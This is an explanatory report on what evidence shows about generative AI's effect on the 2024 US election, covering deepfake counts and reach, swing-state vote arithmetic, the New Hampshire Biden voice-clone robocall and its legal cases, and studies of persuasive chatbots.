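# Evidence on generative AI's role in the 2024 United States election

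## What it would take to show that AI affected the election

Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, had reached the general public only two years earlier, and many officials and researchers had warned that it would fill the campaign with convincing fakes. Commentators have disagreed ever since about what it did. *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes one camp that was quick to say AI is undermining democracy and another that called 2024 the "AI election that wasn't". The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what would count as evidence.

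### Terms

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) describes generative AI as software that uses statistical models to generalise patterns in existing data, and then either rearranges that data or makes something new. The term became prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review of research on AI and elections.

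A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A voice clone is a deepfake of someone's voice, built from recordings of it. CISA uses "deepfake" more broadly, for realistic synthetic media, including text, about events that never happened. The narrower definition is more useful for elections because people worried mostly about fakes of candidates, whose real words and movements somebody can check.

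Many fake videos involve no AI. A producer can make a staged video by hiring an actor to play a witness. An editor can make what researchers call a "cheap fake" by slowing down genuine footage, cutting a sentence in half or putting an old picture under a new caption. Any of these may fool a viewer as thoroughly as a deepfake does, but none is evidence about AI's effect on an election. The distinction matters because most of the disinformation in elections worldwide in 2024, up to September, used misleading edits to genuine material or other conventional methods, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024).

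Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. AI-generated content can be neither. For example, candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI to address voters in languages they did not speak, which is not necessarily deceptive.

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape opinion, often by a state using fake accounts or websites. American intelligence agencies use the related term "election influence" for both overt and covert efforts by foreign governments or their agents, according to the House January 6 Committee's report. They treat "interference" as the subset of influence aimed at the technical side of voting, such as registration and the count. Changing the tally would therefore be interference, while a fake video about ballots is only influence.

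### The warnings

In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) on 28 December, Oren Etzioni, an AI specialist at the University of Washington, said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation". He imagined voters seeing a fake of President Biden being rushed to hospital days before the election. He said he could not prove his forecast and hoped to be wrong.

On 10 January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. The ranking drew on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders. It was worldwide and covered misinformation of every kind, although an accompanying Forum article attributed the growing concern largely to AI's potential to flood information systems with false narratives. The survey recorded what respondents feared and did not measure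 anything that had happened.

In a fact sheet dated 18 January, CISA told election officials that generative AI would probably bring no new risks in 2024 but might amplify old ones. Its examples were false information about when and where to vote, cloned voices of election staff, and fake voter calls that overwhelm an office's phone lines.

These warnings combine claims that need separate proof. The warning of a "tsunami" is about quantity. The hospital video would have to be made and then find an audience. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, was talking about a further step, the effect on voters' preferences, when she compared political deepfakes to "an atomic bomb". *Don't Panic Yet* sets out the steps: someone must make the content, people must see it, and it must then persuade them. If one step fails, the later ones can't happen, and proof of an early step doesn't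 prove a later one.

### Did anyone make it?

The best evidence that content came from an AI tool is the maker's testimony, or the account and request logged by the company that runs the tool. Courts and regulators can compel people to produce those logs. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that investigators identified the man who made a fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. For state-run operations, intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence, and they tend to publish their conclusions but keep the underlying material secret.

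People usually go wrong by judging by eye whether something is AI-generated. During the campaign, a claim spread that photographs of a crowd at a Harris event were AI fakes, on the grounds that the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had been there, that journalists had taken their own pictures, and that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd. Such doubts help people with something to hide, since a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". People also mistakenly blame AI for videos staged with actors.

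### How much was there?

A count of fakes means little without a total to compare it with, such as all political posts or all false claims in the same period. Social media platforms hold those totals. An AI company may know how many images its tool produced, but it generally cannot track them once a user has saved them.

Outside researchers have tried to count uses of AI themselves. Brennen and colleagues, at New York University, worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to build an archive of AI use in campaigns. The consultants sent in very little, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. The researchers then went through Meta's and Google's public ad libraries by hand, looking for a small grey line that marked an ad as digitally created, because the downloadable data did not include that label. They ended up with 71 examples. A team at Purdue University, which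 also collected posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017.

The true number of cases may be higher than 71, because a collection of known cases misses any that nobody noticed. Such a collection also leans towards cases journalists had already covered, and it can include uses of AI that were not deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined cases from elections around the world. Its findings, as quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, include that half of the AI use was not deceptive and that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI.

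### Who saw it?

Private companies hold almost all the evidence of how many people a post or call reached. A platform can tell from its logs how many separate accounts displayed a post and roughly where their owners were. Phone companies have equivalent records for calls. Everyone else sees at most a public view counter. Researchers once had better access, but Brennen and colleagues report that X and Facebook have eliminated or severely cut back the tools that provided it. Researchers now rely largely on what the companies choose to release.

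View counts don't show how many voters saw a fake, because the same person may watch it five times and another viewer may live in Canada. More importantly, they don't show whether the fake persuaded anyone. Some people watch a fake because a news story has just exposed it, and others already agreed with it. The Munich Security Conference cites research in which most disinformation reached only a small fraction of voters, mostly committed partisans. A fake with ten million views may therefore have reached no undecided voters in Michigan.

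### Did it change turnout or votes?

The effect of AI-generated content is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers cannot observe the election without that content, so they compare people who saw it with people who did not. The cleanest way is an experiment in which they show the content to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. Turnout is easier to study than vote choice because public records in the United States show who voted but not whom they voted for. With a list of the people a message reached, a researcher could check whether they voted at a lower rate than similar people who did not receive it.

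Academics do most of this work, and their results for ordinary campaigning are sobering for anyone who sells it. *Don't Panic Yet* collects several:

- Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections and found an average effect on candidate choice of zero. Nine new experiments of their own averaged zero as well.
- Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) followed an eight-month online campaign that showed some 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each. It produced small differences in turnout.
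- Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, and detected no change in turnout or in how favourably people saw the candidates.

None of these experiments tested deepfakes. Their results are a reason to expect small effects, but a shocking fake in the last week before the election might affect voters differently from one of several hundred ads.

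Intelligence agencies do not supply the missing evidence about effects on votes. *Foreign Threats to the 2020 U.S. Federal Elections* (2021), the US Intelligence Community's assessment of the previous presidential election, states that the agencies monitor the intentions, capabilities and actions of foreign actors and had not assessed any impact on the outcome. The lack of a finding about votes in such a report is therefore not evidence for or against an effect.

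The common error is to assume that a fake changed an election result because it came first. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party then lost unexpectedly, but it is still uncertain what part the recording played. The Munich Security Conference compared results with earlier polls and found no clear signs that AI had swung an election. This method is better than nothing, but it is imprecise. A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and the margins that decided the 2024 election were smaller.

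### How large an effect would have mattered

A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins the state. Trump won 312 to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*. Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin together had 44 votes, so Harris would have reached exactly 270 by carrying all three.

The official popular vote figures below come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Governor Shapiro Certifies 2024 Presidential Election Results* (2024), the State of Michigan's *Certificate of Ascertainment of the Electors of the President and Vice President* (2024) and the State of Wisconsin's *Certificate of Ascertainment for President, Vice President, and Presidential Electors* (2024). Each voter who switches from Trump to Harris closes the gap by two votes, because he loses one and she gains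 one. The number of switchers needed to change a state's result is therefore just over half the margin.

| State | Trump | Harris | Trump's margin | Switchers needed | Electoral votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pennsylvania | 3,543,308 | 3,423,042 | 120,266 | 60,134 | 19 |
| Michigan | 2,816,636 | 2,736,533 | 80,103 | 40,052 | 15 |
| Wisconsin | 1,697,626 | 1,668,229 | 29,397 | 14,699 | 10 |
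| Total | 8,057,570 | 7,827,804 | 229,766 | 114,885 | 44 |

If AI decided the election by changing minds, at least 114,885 Trump voters, in the right proportions across the three states, would otherwise have chosen Harris. That is about one in 140 of the 16.1 million people who voted for president there. If AI instead kept Harris supporters at home, the number doubles to about 230,000, because each lost vote changes the margin by one rather than two.

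Suppose, using invented figures, that a deepfake damaging to Harris reaches one million voters in these three states and switches one in every thousand of them to Trump. Those 1,000 switches would widen Trump's combined margin by 2,000 votes, or less than 1%. Even if all 1,000 switchers lived in Wisconsin, the closest of the three states, they would be only about a fifteenth of the number needed to decide the state.

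To reverse the result with the same audience, the fake would have to change the votes of more than 11% of the people who saw it. Showing it to every voter in the three states at the original rate would switch about 16,000 votes, a seventh of the number needed. Reversing the result would take about 115 fakes like the original, each persuading different people in the right places. The serious version of the "flood" argument is that many such fakes could add up, so their number matters as well as the fame of any one. A thousand votes could also easily decide a county race or a close state legislative race, which far fewer researchers study.

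### Finding no effect and showing there was none

Suppose a researcher shows the invented deepfake to 2,000 people, leaves another 2,000 alone, and finds that both groups plan to vote exactly the same way. With groups of that size, chance alone could hide a true shift of about three percentage points, so the result would not show that the deepfake had no effect. If every voter in the three states had seen the fake, a three-point shift would have been four times what was needed to change who won the presidency. The researcher would need about four million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the one-in-a-thousand effect by simply comparing how the groups vote.

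The same caution applies to reviews of the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* summarizes the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, as finding no significant evidence that AI altered election results. The weight of that finding depends on how thoroughly the institute's researchers could look for such evidence.

Still, one can rule out a large effect without ruling out every small one. The imaginary experiment cannot exclude a shift of one in a thousand, but it comfortably excludes 11 in a hundred, which a fake with an audience of one million would have needed to decide the election. If the largest audience consistent with the logs, multiplied by the largest effect consistent with the experiments, falls well short of 114,885, that fake did not decide the election. This calculation requires a reliable audience figure, which only the platforms could supply for most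 AI-made content in 2024. Brennen and colleagues accept that the worst predictions failed, but they think that, without more data, it is just as rash to declare that AI made no difference.

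## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and its prosecution

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote on Tuesday. No AI fake of the 2024 campaign is better documented. Investigators obtained emails, text messages, payment records and a long interview with the man responsible. Their findings are set out in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies and broadcasters.

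### How Kramer made the call

Steve Kramer was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays messages to lists of phone numbers, to make "probably 25k" robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran the script through voice software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

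Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, because he thought it would get people's attention. The fake Biden complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats and independents into their primary, and told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

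Kramer also faked the caller ID, which required no AI. He wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. He searched campaign finance filings and chose the mobile number of a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Biden had stayed off the ballot because New Hampshire was holding its primary in January, even though the national party had given South Carolina the first primary.

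At about 6:17 that evening, a stranger called the former chair about a political call that seemed to have come from her phone. By about eight o'clock, she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She spent the rest of that night and all of Monday correcting the message. An industry group that traces illegal calls led investigators to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put some of the calls onto the phone network. Lingo pointed them to Life Corporation, which pointed them to its sister company Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. The magician told his story publicly on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

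### How many calls there were

The FCC counted 9,581 calls, a figure that Life Corporation confirmed in its reply to a subpoena. This count is better than the earlier estimates because the company placed the calls itself. In early February 2024, New Hampshire's attorney general estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. The upper figure matches the number Kramer ordered, and the lower one matches his later statement to investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats. Kramer had planned for the calls to finish by 8:45 p.m., but the last one went out at 7:12.

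Even the figure of 9,581 counts calls started rather than people who listened, since Kramer told the company to play the message to answering machines as well as to anyone who picked up.

### Did it keep anyone from voting?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the call reduced turnout, and there is little evidence about individual recipients. Three of them later sued Kramer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three realised that the caller was not Biden and voted. They are not a random sample, because a person who was fooled and stayed at home might never have learned of the deception, or might not have wanted to describe it in court. The FCC's account includes a woman who told the former party chair that she had received a call from President Biden. She may have believed it, although she wanted to be taken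 off the calling list, and it is unknown whether she voted.

Researchers could still use public voting records to compare turnout among people who got the call and people who did not. The file name of Kramer's list suggests that it held people who voted in the 2020 Democratic primary, and the phone companies' records show which numbers received a call. If the list held 25,000 names, about 15,000 people on it would have received no call. With groups of that size, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a two-point drop in turnout, or about 190 fewer voters. Whether the two groups were otherwise alike depends on the order in which the company dialled the numbers.

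The comparison would also mix the effect of the call with the effect of its correction, which came quickly. News organisations were reporting the fake by Monday, and the White House confirmed that day that Biden had not recorded it. A recipient who believed the call on Sunday evening had all of Monday to learn it was fake. Some may even have voted because the attempt annoyed them.

The call didn't change who won the primary. Biden won as a write-in candidate with roughly 64% of the vote, about 55,000 votes ahead of his nearest rival, Dean Phillips. That margin is more than five times the number of calls, so Biden would have won without them even if each one had taken a vote from Phillips. There is also no obvious way the robocall could have affected the general election, since Biden withdrew in July and Harris carried New Hampshire in November.

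Robocalls had also been used to discourage voting before. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026), an Associated Press report, recalls that in 2020 two conservative hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, arranged calls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. AI let Kramer imitate the president's voice within a morning and for $150. He told investigators that using the AI voice of a known politician produces a "tremendous jump" in how many people respond to a poll. This is a salesman's estimate, but it plausibly explains why he wanted the clone.

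### Four legal cases

The robocall led to a criminal trial, two FCC enforcement cases and a private lawsuit. They applied different laws and ended differently.

| Case | Law | What the accuser had to prove | Standard of proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire v. Kramer | State crimes of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | A knowing attempt to deter voters by deception; posing as a candidate | Beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
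| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | Knowingly false caller ID, with intent to defraud or cause harm | Lower civil standard; Kramer offered no defence | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo | FCC rules on verifying caller ID | No finding needed after the settlement | None applied | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| Three voters and the League of Women Voters v. Kramer | Voting Rights Act, Telephone Consumer Protection Act, two state election laws | Attempted intimidation; an artificial voice used without consent; missing or false information about the caller | More likely than not; Kramer did not appear | $7,500 for each voter and an injunction, November 2025 |

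None of these laws required proof that anybody stayed home. The FCC noted that ordinary fraud law requires a victim who acted on the lie, whereas the caller ID law requires only the intent to deceive. The voter suppression charge was also for an attempt. The fines and damages are therefore good evidence of what Kramer did, but not of how many people didn't vote because of the call.

### The jury's acquittal

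Prosecutors tried Kramer on 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a straw poll, not an election protected by the suppression law, because the national party had not approved it. On the impersonation charges, the defence said that Biden was not a declared candidate in New Hampshire and that the recording never gave his name.

The charges rested on the view that the primary was a real election and Biden was a candidate in it. New Hampshire held the primary under state law, with ballots cast and counted, and the suppression law would be of little use if a national party could nullify it by disapproving of the date. Biden's name was not on the printed ballot, but an organised campaign was asking people to write it in, and most Democratic primary voters did. The recording did not need to name Biden, because Kramer had commissioned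 a copy of his voice and expected everyone to recognise it.

Kramer also said that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, which bore on whether he was trying to deter anyone from voting. The evidence collected by the FCC is mixed. He told investigators that he had picked the former chair's number because she had contacts in the media and he knew she would "blow it up", which is consistent with wanting publicity. But on Monday morning he texted the magician a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace the call. The magician said Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer stayed silent for five weeks, until the magician had already exposed him and he had little choice but to speak. This delay counts against his explanation, because someone giving a warning has to reveal at some point that it was one.

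In June 2025 the jury found Kramer not guilty on every count. Juries do not give reasons, so it is impossible to say whether the jurors doubted that the primary counted, that Biden was a candidate, or that Kramer meant to stop people voting. A reasonable doubt about one element of a charge is enough to acquit. He had admitted commissioning the call, so that was not in dispute.

### The fines and the lawsuit

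The FCC's $6 million fine was for false caller ID, though people often describe it as a fine for using AI. The agency checked a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each call in the sample, and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and harmful. At the same rate, a fine for all the calls would have been about $19 million. The FCC cited the cloned voice as evidence of intent to deceive and as a reason for a severe penalty. Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposed penalty in May 2024 but never responded to it.

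The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, but the carrier settled for $1 million. It also agreed to check its customers more carefully and to follow strict procedures for verifying caller ID. These procedures matter because people are more likely to believe a false number when a carrier has vouched for it.

The three voters filed their lawsuit with the national and New Hampshire branches of the League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to vote. Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025, and Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a consent judgment shortly afterwards. Kramer never responded to the amended complaint and did not attend the hearing in September 2025. When a defendant fails to respond, the court can enter a default judgment, in which it accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a violation of the law.

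In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $7,500. She started with $500 under the federal phone law and $1,000 under each of two state election laws, then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. She considered the League's proposed order, which told Kramer in general terms to obey several statutes, too vague. Her version barred him from specific acts anywhere in the United States, such as sending automated election calls with a doctored recording of someone who had not consented. In November the court entered default judgment with the $7,500 awards and an injunction.

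The civil judgment is consistent with Kramer's criminal acquittal. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire pointed out that the civil claims came under different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. Kramer also contested the criminal case but ignored the civil one, so no civil court tested his defence.

That defence would have been little use against most of the civil claims. Liability under the phone law depends on whether an artificial voice called someone without consent, whether or not Biden was a candidate or the party had approved the primary. One of the state laws covers any call that hides its origin and contains information about a candidate or party, and the recording mentioned both Donald Trump and the Democrats. The Voting Rights Act claim is less certain, because courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the relevant section. The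 magistrate judge assumed that they could without deciding the point.

No evidence has emerged that Kramer has paid the fine or the damages. The FCC gave him 30 days to pay the fine and can refer it to the Justice Department for collection if it remains unpaid.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the robocall, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Fortune (2024) reported that the ruling allowed recipients of such calls to sue and gave state attorneys general a new way to pursue the callers.

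The rule is about consent, although news stories called it a ban. The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* explains that political robocalls to mobile phones need the recipient's prior agreement, while those to landlines do not. The ruling also changed less for calls like Kramer's than its timing suggests, because his message was a recording and the law would have covered it even if he had hired a human impressionist. The ruling matters more for software that talks with voters live, without a recording.

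In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request includes AI voices. Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, objected that the calls would "bring chaos so close to Election Day", according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). The group's president, David McIntosh, replied that political speech should be treated like automated calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments, which already have looser rules.

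The waiver would keep the 2024 definition of AI voices as "artificial" but let political callers use them on mobile phones without asking recipients first. Swenson reports that recipients could still opt out, that a caller could ring each person at most three times in 30 days, and that some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. But Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, told her that the change would weaken a major deterrent.

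A waiver of the consent rule would not have affected Kramer's $6 million fine, which was for violating the caller ID law. Of the $7,500 awarded to each voter, at most $1,500 depended on the consent rule. A caller who cloned a politician's voice but displayed his real number would gain more from a waiver, because lack of consent might be the easiest violation to prove against him.

The comment period closed on 19 October. EPIC, a privacy group that had urged the FCC to reject the request, was still publicising its opposition on 30 October. The FCC does not appear to have made a decision before the midterm elections on 3 November, which would leave the consent rule in force.

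## AI-made misinformation on social media: its amount, spread and effect

Only the platforms hold full records of social media posts, and the most quoted figure on AI-made misinformation in 2024 comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In December 2024 Meta published *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. He called any impact "modest and limited in scope".

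### What Meta's figure counts

Meta paid outside organisations to check posts and attach ratings such as "false" or "altered", and Clegg's figure is a share of those ratings. It counts AI content only on elections, politics and social topics, but the total it is divided by appears to include misinformation on every subject, even miracle cures. For example, if fact-checkers issued 100,000 ratings, 900 of them for political AI content, Meta could truthfully report 0.9%. But if only 30,000 of the ratings concerned politics, AI's share of political misinformation would be 3%.

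The figure also combines the United States election with ten others, including those in India, Brazil and the European Union. If 10,000 of the invented ratings were American, including 500 of the 900 AI ones, AI's share of the American ratings would be 5%. Meta published neither the numbers behind its percentage nor a separate figure for the United States, so outsiders can't check the actual share.

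Fact-checkers' ratings are also a poor guide to how many views AI-made posts receive. Suppose fact-checkers rate 1,000 posts. Nine are AI-made and average 500,000 views each, while the other 991 average 50,000. The AI-made posts then account for 0.9% of the ratings but about 8% of the views. If they averaged fewer views than the other posts, their share of views would be below 0.9%.

Audiences for deepfakes on social media varied widely. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 that appeared between May and December 2024. Views peaked at 79.9 million for deepfakes published on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew. Those published outside the week before a major campaign event averaged about 1.5 million. That average probably overstates the audience of a typical deepfake, because the researchers relied largely on cases that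 fact-checkers and journalists had noticed.

Fact-checkers can also count only the AI content they recognise, and AI-generated text is especially hard to recognise. Even known fakes can go unlabelled. ISD's *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* describes a fake video of Harris talking nonsense, which fact-checkers had exposed in 2023. It reappeared in July 2024, and unlabelled copies on X drew over 1.6 million views in total.

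Meta's count does not cover X or Telegram. Clegg noted that fake videos about the election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared there rather than on Meta's apps. He also reported that Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and Biden in the month before the election. People did want such images, although one person could make many requests and many may have been jokes. The figure does not measure how many people then used another company's tool.

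In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, so it cannot calculate the same share for later American elections. It could still do so in countries where it kept paying fact-checkers.

### Counts by outside researchers

*News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* gives a higher share. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, catalogued 941 viral falsehoods about the election and found that 6% involved AI. The most common method, used in 147 entries, was to assert something without evidence. In an earlier tally in the project's *Track the trends*, 45 of 672 entries, or 7%, involved AI, so the share did not rise as the catalogue grew.

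The charity's 6% and Meta's figure of less than 1% can both be correct. The charity's staff selected viral falsehoods about the election, while Meta's ratings covered many countries and, apparently, many other subjects. The charity's figure is therefore more relevant to the US election, but both figures count a fake with 10,000 views the same as one with 10 million.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the review of 78 deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections. The 39 cases they judged not deceptive included parodies and chatbots that gave wrong answers about voting. Such answers can mislead people without anyone intending it.

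For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of hiring an editor or voice actor to make something similar, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the database featured a hired actor and no AI. Their review is informative about how people used AI, but it can't measure how common AI-made misinformation was, because WIRED collected only AI cases. The count of 78 may also be far too low, since a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had 133 entries.

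Collections of this kind can also be skewed toward short periods. Of the 231 deepfakes that Postiglione and colleagues gathered, 149 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August. The researchers link this surge to the Democratic convention, which ran from 19 to 22 August, but acknowledge that their data show only a correlation. Another likely cause is that Elon Musk's company xAI had just added an image generator with few restrictions to Grok, its chatbot on X, and users promptly made pictures of the candidates with it.

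### How three deepfakes spread

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* in November 2024. Its researchers monitored the year's major elections and commissioned an analysis of how three of the most prominent American deepfakes spread. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of the report, they found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in elections earlier that year, though the volume was still moderate. They described six types of incident:

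- deepfakes that smeared candidates
- automated accounts aimed at voters, many with apparent links to Russia or China
- claims that genuine events were AI fakes
- parodies that other people reposted as if they were real
- fake American news outlets linked to Russia and Iran
- invented celebrity endorsements, such as Taylor Swift backing Trump.

One of the three traced deepfakes was a spoof Harris advert by Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, in which a clone of her voice called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Musk reposted it without the label, and its spread peaked afterwards. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views, and none showed signs of being a bot. Indicator's *Faked Up 11*, a newsletter on digital deception, expressed doubt that anyone had believed Harris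 said those words. That seems right for most viewers, since she insults herself and the president she served under in the script.

Another was a doctored picture of the July attempt on Trump's life, in which the Secret Service agents around him appear to smile. Three news providers and a fact-checking organisation were among its most influential sharers. They reported that it was fake, but their coverage also helped it spread. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) links a second surge two weeks later to a mistake by Meta, whose systems had put the doctored picture's fact-check label on the genuine photograph. So some people who saw the fake were reading about the fact-checking itself.

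Sam Stockwell, the report's lead author, summarised its conclusion for a parliamentary committee in January 2025. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, he said CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made misinformation meaningfully affected any 2024 result. He said this was because there was little such misinformation compared with other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

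CETaS researchers could trace who shared a deepfake, but they could not tell from sharing data how its viewers voted. They saw no signs of an enormous effect, which they could have noticed, but they had no way to detect a modest one. Stockwell argued in *Lessons Learned* (2025) that researchers urgently needed better access to platform data.

### Real footage called fake

Stockwell was more worried about trust. In evidence to Parliament, he reported that some users could no longer tell whether the election material they saw was authentic. During the American campaign, people claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was a deepfake because his skin looked an odd colour. Others dismissed as fake a genuine photograph of Tim Walz's second cousins supporting Trump.

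The false claim that Harris's campaign had invented a crowd with AI reached a large audience. In *Harris AI crowd size conspiracy theory runs rampant on TikTok*, the liberal watchdog Media Matters found that one video making it had over 3.7 million views. A fake crowd picture did exist, adding to the confusion. ISD traced it to a self-described parody account, but a right-wing influencer blamed a Harris staffer in a post that drew 3.6 million views.

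None of the counts of AI-made content properly captures posts that call real photographs fake, because such posts need no AI and a fact-checker would list them with ordinary misinformation. It is also unclear how much harm these posts did. Many of the people who doubted Harris's crowds presumably opposed her anyway, and the view counts don't show whether anyone lost trust in photographs generally.

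### Does little content mean little effect?

Not by itself. One widely seen fake could matter more than a thousand that nobody watches, and would barely register in a count.

*Don't Panic Yet* makes a better argument, that most disinformation reaches a small, partisan audience who seek it out and already have plenty to read. Additional AI-made material therefore competes for the same limited attention. It could still reinforce this audience's views and make them more likely to vote, but committed partisans usually vote anyway, which leaves less room for an effect on turnout.

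Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates suggest that if a campaign would have paid an editor to make a similar picture, AI saved it some money and did little else. This argument is convincing for well-funded campaigns but weaker for hobbyists, who would be unlikely to spend $200 on a joke about Harris. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of the invented stories about pet-eating or the false claims about federal hurricane relief, two major falsehoods from the final weeks.

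In a survey by McAfee, a security company that sells a deepfake detector, about 30% of respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. Gilbert + Tobin's summary gives the figure as 48% of Americans, but that percentage covers only the 63% of respondents who said they had seen a deepfake in the previous 60 days.

Respondents were poorly placed to answer because they would have had to recognise deepfakes reliably and know how they would have voted without them. Utah Valley University's *UVU Study Reveals Concerning Information Regarding AI-Generated Content Prior to Utah Elections* reports that people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes were no better at telling whether they had just seen one than people who knew nothing about them. "Influence" may also include a Harris supporter becoming more determined to vote for her after seeing an insulting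 fake.

Another survey shows how inaccurate such answers can be. Security Hero's *AI Deepfakes in 2024 Election* claimed that deepfake videos had swayed 81.5% of voters and that 36% had changed their vote entirely. Its sample of 1,474 people contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. If a third of American voters had switched sides because of deepfakes, pollsters would almost certainly have noticed.

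### An experiment with persuasive chatbots

Experiments can measure influence without asking people to guess at it. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the election. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, and had it discuss either policy or personality. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged three to five rounds of messages with the chatbot, and then rated their preference again.

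The conversations moved preferences about 2.9 points towards the chatbot's candidate. When the pro-Harris chatbot talked about policy, Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards her. Roughly a third of the overall shift, or one point on the scale, remained about six weeks later. Lin and colleagues found that these effects were larger than those usually seen from video advertising.

A three-point shift in preference changes the vote by much less than three points. Somebody who moves from 10 to 13 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Such a shift might change votes only among people near the middle of the scale.

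The same team found shifts of about 10 points in experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In Massachusetts, strong opponents of a 2024 ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved nearly 15 points after talking to a chatbot that favoured it. Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, so a few minutes of argument changed their views of him less.

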